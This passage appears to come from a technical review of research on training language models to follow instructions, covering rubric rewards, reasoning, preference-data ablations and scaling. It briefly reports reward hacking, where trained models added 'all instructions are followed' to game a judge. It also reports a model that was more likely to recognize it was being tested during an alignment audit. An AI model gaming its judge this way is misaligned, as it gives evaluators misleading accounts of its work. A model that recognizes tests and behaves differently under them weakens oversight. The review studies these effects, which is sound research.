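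A 72-billion-parameter model writes a checklist by looking at responses of varying quality, listing the ways they could fail, and giving each item a weight. The same model then scores a response on each item from 0 to 100. If code can check an item, the method averages the model's score with the code's result. The weighted average over all items decides which response is chosen.

| Scorer | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
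|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench both test detailed constraints, and the FollowBench figure is the share of prompts with every constraint met. The reward models improved general chat but lowered scores on two of the three constraint tests. The checklist was the only scorer that lowered none of the four scores, though it left strict IFEval essentially unchanged and the Skywork model did much better on AlpacaEval. The title's claim holds for explicit constraints but is too broad for chat. The Skywork model was also better than the checklist at picking the preferred response on a standard test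 of reward models, so accuracy on that test didn't predict which scorer would improve constraint following more.

Whether a checklist helped depended on its quality. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists from the prompts, without any responses as input, strict IFEval fell to 69.5 and FollowBench rose only to 72.8. Scoring again took the most time, about four days on eight H100 processors, while training took about three hours.

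Huang's team found a smaller benefit from rubrics in open-ended chat. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge that gave each response a single rating led to an average score of 40.1 with a rubric, versus 35.8 without one. Comparing each response with one from GPT-4o did about as well as the rubric (39.9).

*AdvancedIF* describes rubric training on a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers trained one model to write rubrics like an expert's and another to judge whether responses meet them. Training the judge raised its agreement with human experts from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. But the first models trained with this judge learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses. To address this, the team added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against unfinished responses.

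The full method raised the AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1, but the IFEval score hardly changed from 89.9. The reward was 1 only if the response met every criterion. In the earlier group of four summaries, this rule would turn the rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 into 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a response with one stray comma would get the same reward as one that broke two constraints.

This strict rule scored higher overall than a partial reward for the share of criteria met, which scored 53.6. AdvancedIF also counts only responses that meet every criterion, so the test matched the strict reward. The partial reward still scored 8 points higher on multi-turn conversations. The team reports an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mixture did better than the partial reward.

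Recent work focuses more on errors in the rubric itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divides criteria into essential, important and optional ones and adds common pitfalls, so a missing safety check lowers the reward more than a dull style does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models write a checklist for the same question, and the method keeps only the items that most of them support. This applies data cleaning by majority vote to the reward instead of the preference pairs. *CM2* (2026) extends checklists to conversations in which the model uses tools. Writing the checklists costs about $0.10 per conversation. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the judge tools for gathering evidence before it rules on each criterion.

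### Training for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards only a correct final answer, so a model could get better at mathematics while ignoring instructions such as "exactly three bullets". Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable constraints. They trained four Qwen2.5 base models in several ways. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

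| Training | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Constraint following fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training method. However, three of the four models met all constraints at most 10% of the time before training and lost at most about 2 points, which could be chance. None of the four had been through instruction training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a capable assistant would lose.

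Longer reasoning seems to make models worse at following constraints. When Fu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, it met all constraints 19.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% when the limit was 8,000. Its mathematics accuracy was 11 points higher with the longer limit. One explanation is that the constraint has less effect on the answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning supports this explanation, since it raised Qwen3-32B's constraint-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%.

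Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps models follow instructions. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning, using the same parameters. In the CALIF experiments, before any further training, it met every criterion for 41.1% of AdvancedIF's complex single-turn prompts with reasoning and 30.9% without. Reducing reasoning also lowered the overall AdvancedIF scores of GPT-5 (77.9 to 75.5) and Claude 4 Sonnet (63.8 to 58.2), though Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed. The losses on MathIF therefore probably come more from what the training rewarded than from reasoning itself.

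If so, adding constraints to the reward should repair the damage, and it largely does. VerIF raised the IFEval score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on long reasoning, from 59.9 to 75.6. The model's GSM8K score rose from 87.0 to 90.0, while its score on harder mathematics fell from 35.0 to 33.6. Pyatkin's team applied constraint rewards directly to base models, using a chat template that encouraged reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B reached about 54 on IFBench, 8 to 10 points above the post-trained models of the same families. These runs allowed much longer responses, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Despite following constraints well, the Qwen model was a very poor general assistant, winning only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

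Some users also want to control the reasoning, for instance by asking a model to check every figure in a report before summarizing it. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) argues that the usual methods are poorly suited to this because SFT on complete reasoning traces teaches only one of many valid ways to solve a problem, and GRPO penalizes a whole trace for one local mistake. The paper proposes training on small edits instead, so the model can learn to correct the step that broke the instruction without changing the rest of its reasoning.

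## Studies that vary several components

In the reward experiments, the choice of training prompts often changed the result as much as the choice of scorer. Such effects are easier to compare when one team varies several components under the same conditions. Two of the studies below did this for post-training and tested instruction following. The studies with larger grids of experiments cover pretraining and measure other abilities, so applying their results to instruction following requires a further inference.

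### A ranking for preference training

Ivison and colleagues (2024) give what is probably the fullest ranking of the components of preference training. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had already undergone SFT, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for PPO. They scored the resulting models on 11 tests in six categories. The instruction-following category averages IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, so a third of its score comes from a constraint checker and the rest from an LLM judge.

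| What changed | Instruction following | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SFT only) | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Preference data: 14 datasets, all with DPO | 43.4 to 52.8 | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm: PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | +0.1 on average | +0.7 on average |
| Reward model: 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 54.4 to 55.8 | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| PPO prompts: more mathematics and code | 55.8 to 54.0 | 62.8 to 62.4 |

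The team ranked data quality first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and targeted prompts. Data quality also clearly comes first for instruction following. The order of the other three is based on overall scores, but for instruction following alone, using the larger reward model improved scores more on average than using PPO did.

The team's headline gain of about 8 points from good data is the difference between training on the best dataset and doing no preference training. A developer who already trains on preference pairs should expect a smaller gain. Switching from Nectar, the second-best dataset overall, to the best version of UltraFeedback raised the instruction-following score by 5.0 points.

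The team also tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms, so comparing the best and worst results for each favors data. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets on which they ran both algorithms. They cut four of these to about 61,000 pairs each, while the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had about 20,000. The table shows the instruction-following scores.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
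| StackExchange | 46.7 | 47.4 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.8 | 49.7 | −1.1 |
| Anthropic-HH | 46.6 | 47.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 48.4 | 47.4 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 54.4 | +1.6 |

Averaged across the two algorithms, the typical gap between two of these datasets is 3.4 points. Changing the algorithm moved the score by 1.0 point on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. The choice of dataset therefore still had about three times as large an effect as the choice of algorithm.

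The average change of 0.1 from PPO combines gains on AlpacaEval with an implied loss on IFEval. PPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.4 points on average, and the older AlpacaEval score also tended to rise, so the category average could only stay flat if IFEval fell by roughly 3 points or more. Similarly, when Ivison's team trained with PPO for longer, AlpacaEval kept improving but IFEval fell. In this setup, a developer who needs a model to follow exact constraints, such as writing three bullets, might therefore prefer DPO, while one who wants answers that a judge rates highly might prefer PPO. The effect of the algorithm depends heavily on what the reward measures, however. When Pyatkin's team used a constraint checker as the reward, reinforcement learning beat DPO on IFEval by 9 to 10 points.

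### Which part of the preference data matters

The 14 datasets differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size, so the main comparison doesn't show what made the best one good. Three side experiments on UltraFeedback provide limited evidence on this question.

In the first, the team changed how they chose the preferred response. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing by the average of the separate scores gave 52.8 on instruction following, compared with 51.1 for the overall score. In the second, they built sets of 10,000 pairs with responses from strong, middling or weak models, which gave 47.6, 48.2 and 46.2. In the third, they trained on prompts from one source at a time, with scores from 45.4 to 50.3. Some of that spread may be due to size, since the subsets ranged from 811 pairs to about 21,000.

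Ivison and colleagues conclude that good labels matter more than good responses. The results don't really support this for instruction following, because changing the labels moved the score by 1.7 points and changing the source of the responses moved it by up to 2.0. However, responses from stronger models brought no clear benefit.

The team chose between public datasets and ways of scoring them, but didn't compare a faulty dataset with a corrected version of itself, so their experiments don't test data cleaning. They also chose their training settings in pilot runs on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which may have given those two datasets a small advantage.

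The choice of test also affects how datasets rank. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data raised the instruction-following score to 50.7, well above the scores for most of the other datasets. But it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and its overall average was the lowest of the 14 datasets. A developer who looked only at the average would discard some of the better data for instruction-following.

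### Better reward models and a second base model

Improving the reward model had little effect. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on 260,000 pairs from several datasets, instead of 61,000 from UltraFeedback, raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the overall average of the language model trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. The 70-billion-parameter reward model helped mostly on the math test GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

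This result may not apply to newer reward models, since the curated data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 led to gains of 6 to 9 points on chat benchmarks. Ivison's team suspected that their larger mixture contained noisy data, so their experiment may be better evidence about adding more pairs than about adding good ones.

They also repeated part of the work using Llama 3 8B, with the same training settings. The table shows instruction-following scores with UltraFeedback as the preference data.

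| Training | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 50.4 |
| PPO, reward model of the same size as the trained model | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| PPO, reward model with 70 billion parameters | 55.8 | 55.8 |

With Llama 3, replacing DPO with PPO added 5.6 points, far more than with Llama 2, and enlarging the reward model added nothing. The order of the lower-ranked components therefore seems to depend on the base model. This was a small repeat with one dataset, so it can't show whether data would still rank first.

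Ivison's team never varied the architecture on its own. Moving from Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B changes the pretraining data, the model size and some details of the design. Their ranking therefore can't support a claim that data matters more than architecture for instruction following.

### Many base models and many instruction datasets

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) varied the base model much more widely. They took 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and trained each on 1,000 random examples from each of ten datasets. They also varied sample size, training length and method, producing 1,070 models in total. They mainly report results for ten of the base models, because evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent. Two of their 12 tests, AlpacaEval 2 and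 MT-Bench, measure instruction following, and a judge scores both.

The Alpaca and UltraChat datasets raised scores on most tests for most models, while FLAN lowered most scores. This fits the InstructGPT side experiment, in which labelers preferred OpenAI's own SFT model to one trained on FLAN. LIMA, whose 1,000 examples Zhou's team selected carefully, brought no substantial gains over Alpaca and UltraChat. LIMA's small size can't explain this, since every dataset supplied the same number of examples. On three base models, training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over training on 1,000. That result may not extend to following explicit constraints, because Xia's team found that very large datasets raised IFEval scores.

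**The base model.** Harada and colleagues mapped 757 trained models with t-SNE, which placed models near each other if they had similar log-likelihoods on 1,950 test questions. The models grouped almost perfectly by family and only weakly by training data. The researchers concluded that architecture has a stronger influence than the SFT data.

The model families differ in pretraining data as well as architecture, so this finding can't be attributed to architecture alone. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on a huge body of text still resembles its starting point after training on another 1,000 examples. Models that are close together on the map assign similar probabilities, but they can still differ in how often they write the requested number of bullets. The main results don't show how much of the variation in benchmark scores is due to the model, the data, or their interaction.

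Some base models benefited from almost every dataset, while others gained little from any. Models from the same family responded similarly, whatever language their developers had focused on. The relations between tests were stable across models. For example, a dataset that helped with one mathematics test usually helped with the other. The relations between datasets were much less stable, since two datasets could have similar effects on one model and opposite effects on another. A developer therefore can't safely copy a mixture that worked for a different base model.

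Perplexity may explain part of this. The trained models usually gained more from datasets that their base model already found easy to predict. This was a better guide than the length of the examples or how closely their subject matched the test. The perplexity of a dataset depends on the base model that measures it, so the same examples can be familiar to one model and strange to another. (The study by Necula's team used perplexity differently, to measure how well a trained model predicted new examples.)

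The correlation doesn't mean that developers should keep only the easiest examples. The datasets differed in more than perplexity, and Harada's team didn't make the same instructions easier or harder to predict. Perplexity also may not show whether an answer follows its instruction, since an answer with four bullets may be just as predictable as one with three.

### Crossing model recipes with pretraining text

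A study published in September 2026 varies both data and model design more completely, but for pretraining. The researchers paired each of seven model recipes, dating from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public text collections, from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models from scratch on the combinations.

The training loss can't compare models trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. The team instead used the average score on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and expressed improvements as compute multipliers. A compute multiplier measures how much less computation the new version needs to reach the same score:

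$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the least training compute a version needs to reach the score $s$. To find it, the team trained each version at several compute budgets, adjusted the model's size for each budget, and plotted score against compute. They then took the old version's score at a given budget and found the least compute at which the new version's curve reached that score. If the old version needs $10^{19}$ operations and the new one needs $8.3 \times 10^{17}$, the multiplier is 12.

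At $10^{19}$ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7, so the multiplier from better data was about 3.2 times as large.

### Whether the two gains are independent

To see whether the gains depend on each other, the team fitted an additive model to the scores from all 49 combinations:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mu + m_i + d_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

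Here $\mu$ is the average score, $m_i$ is the effect of recipe $i$, $d_j$ is the effect of dataset $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The recipe and data effects together explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% combines interactions and noise, which the team couldn't separate because they trained each combination only once at this budget.

They conclude that the gains are mostly independent. But the components could still interact strongly even though an additive model explains 88% of the variance. Such a model would explain 91% in the invented two-by-two grid from earlier, where the interaction was large.

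The team's multipliers suggest a considerable interaction. If the compute gains were independent, adopting both the new data and the new recipe would give a multiplier of $12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44$. The measured joint gain was a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. On these figures, the new recipe adds a factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already has the new data, and the new data adds a factor of about 4 for one who already has the new recipe. Noise and the points at which the team read the curves may explain some of the shortfall. The new data gives the larger gain whichever change is adopted first, but multiplying the separate gains would greatly overstate their combined effect.

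### What the recipes and tests leave out

The multiplier of 3.7 includes more than the effect of architecture, because the recipes also differ in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the learning-rate schedule and the method for setting initial parameters. The team tuned the learning rate for the recipes but not every other setting, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars show.

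The setup also left out some strengths of newer architectures. Every model had a context length of 2,048 tokens, so the results don't reflect how well a design handles longer texts. The comparison also ignored whether a design makes the finished model cheaper to run. The team stresses that the main benefit of many model improvements was to make much larger training runs possible, which small runs can't show.

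The tests also favored some kinds of data. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, program code and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The team's explanation is that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of instructions about code or legal documents might have reversed the order. The newest collections were built using classifiers trained to find text that improves model performance, so they had an advantage if that performance was judged with similar tests.

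### Rankings that change with scale

The grid's largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of only about 290 million parameters. The results would transfer to much larger models if each improvement had the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give reasons to doubt this for data. They built QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets from the same web source. For 14 of them they filtered the text or removed duplicates, and for the other nine a language model rewrote some or all of it. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results for each dataset:

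$$L(N,D) = A D^{-\alpha} + B N^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on test text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as $D$ grows, the second shrinks as $N$ grows, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ scale the two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink.

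Ardalani and colleagues report that earlier studies found architecture mainly changes the coefficients, but in their own experiments changes to the data also moved the exponents. A lower coefficient with the same exponent saves the same proportion of tokens at any scale, whereas a different exponent can reverse a ranking. As an invented example, suppose the data term is $D^{-0.30}$ for raw text and $0.8\,D^{-0.25}$ for filtered text, with $D$ in billions of tokens. At 1 billion tokens, filtered text has the lower data term, 0.80 against 1.00 for raw text. The curves cross at about 87 billion tokens, and at 1 trillion tokens raw text has the lower term, 0.126 against 0.142 for filtered text.

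The rankings of filters changed with scale and with whether compute or data limited training. The best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude between datasets. Mixing rewritten text with natural text worked better than using either alone, but the best proportions shifted as models grew. A small experiment could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong filter for a large model.

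The filters' effects on the scaling law also depended on the test text. When the team ranked the filtered datasets by any one part of the scaling law, the rankings from different test sets agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. The average correlations were higher for the datasets with rewritten text, at 0.54 to 0.91. The team measured only pretraining loss. They didn't vary the architecture, so their contrast between data and architecture relies on other people's experiments.

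Architecture probably also changes more than the coefficients in some cases. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes many algorithmic innovations as scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute. In his made-up example, mixture-of-experts layers give a multiplier of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives the historical example of transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced, grew with model size. Small adjustments to a transformer may behave differently from replacing a whole backbone.

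The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore describes small models and is not a reliable estimate for a run a million times larger. It could shrink if filtering matters less for large models, as the grid's researchers suspect, or if the architecture changes work better at scale.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Some statements about much larger models seem to address the same question. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on December 4, 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in the company's model capabilities since 2023. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training.

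Kaplan contrasts algorithmic progress with the total compute of a training run. Better filtering, a new attention layer and a better reward could all count as algorithmic progress, because each can improve a model without a larger run. Neither 机器之心 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports how much each of these contributed, so the contrast does not show that architecture matters more than data. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

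*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attempts the division that Kaplan's statement lacks. It separates the core learning algorithm, methods for long contexts, hardware optimizations, data, and changes that a compute multiplier can't really describe. As an example, it takes nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold reduction, which the post tentatively splits like this:

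| Source of the saving | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms, including architecture | 5 |
| Hardware-specific optimizations | 2.5 |

The factors for data and learning algorithms are roughly similar to the grid's 12.0 and 3.7. But this is weak confirmation, because the factors are guesses that fit a known total, and the writer admits having no experience training language models.

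The post's last category matters most for instruction following. It includes training from human feedback, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gave models new abilities more than they reduced the compute needed for existing ones. A compute multiplier is only useful if the older version can reach the same score. Labelers preferred an InstructGPT model to GPT-3 even though it had less than a hundredth of the parameters, so GPT-3 without post-training might never follow instructions as often as InstructGPT at any practical size. In that case, the multiplier would have no useful value.

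### From pretraining to instruction following

A model with better pretraining doesn't always follow instructions better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which, among other things, teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

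OpenAI's models differ even more. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Post-training can therefore outweigh a sizeable difference in pretraining. However, the index combines many benchmarks, so these gaps don't measure how much the models improved at following length or format constraints.

In the more relevant Llama results from Ivison's team, Llama 3 8B scored higher than Llama 2 13B on reasoning (58.6 against 47.8) and coding (56.4 against 45.1) after the same kind of SFT, but slightly lower on instruction following (42.6 against 44.2). Llama 3 8B still trailed on instruction following after DPO and moved ahead after PPO with a reward model of its own size. The stronger base model thus led in instruction following only with suitable post-training. Similarly, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's knowledge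 score with about half as many pretraining tokens, but had no consistent lead on IFEval after post-training.

Pretraining still limits what later training can do. A model that can't identify the main points of a report won't summarize it well in three bullets, even if it reliably writes exactly three. Pretraining also affects which SFT data works, if Harada and colleagues are right that models learn best from text they already predict well. A better pretraining corpus could therefore change the ranking of instruction datasets as well as raise the scores.

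The September 2026 grid could help test this. Someone could take the four models that pair its oldest or newest recipe with its oldest or newest text, give them all the same instruction training, and score them with a constraint checker. The existing models are probably too small for a demanding test, so training larger ones would be better. Repeating the instruction training with several SFT datasets would also show whether the best instruction data depends on the pretraining.

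Anthropic has some early evidence that better pretraining helps reduce misaligned behavior, which is related to instruction-following. Four Claude models went through post-training at about the same time, and an automated audit then scored this behavior (lower is better). Scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The comparison can't separate the effects of data, architecture and size, and a model that does well in such an audit can still fail to write the requested number of bullet points.
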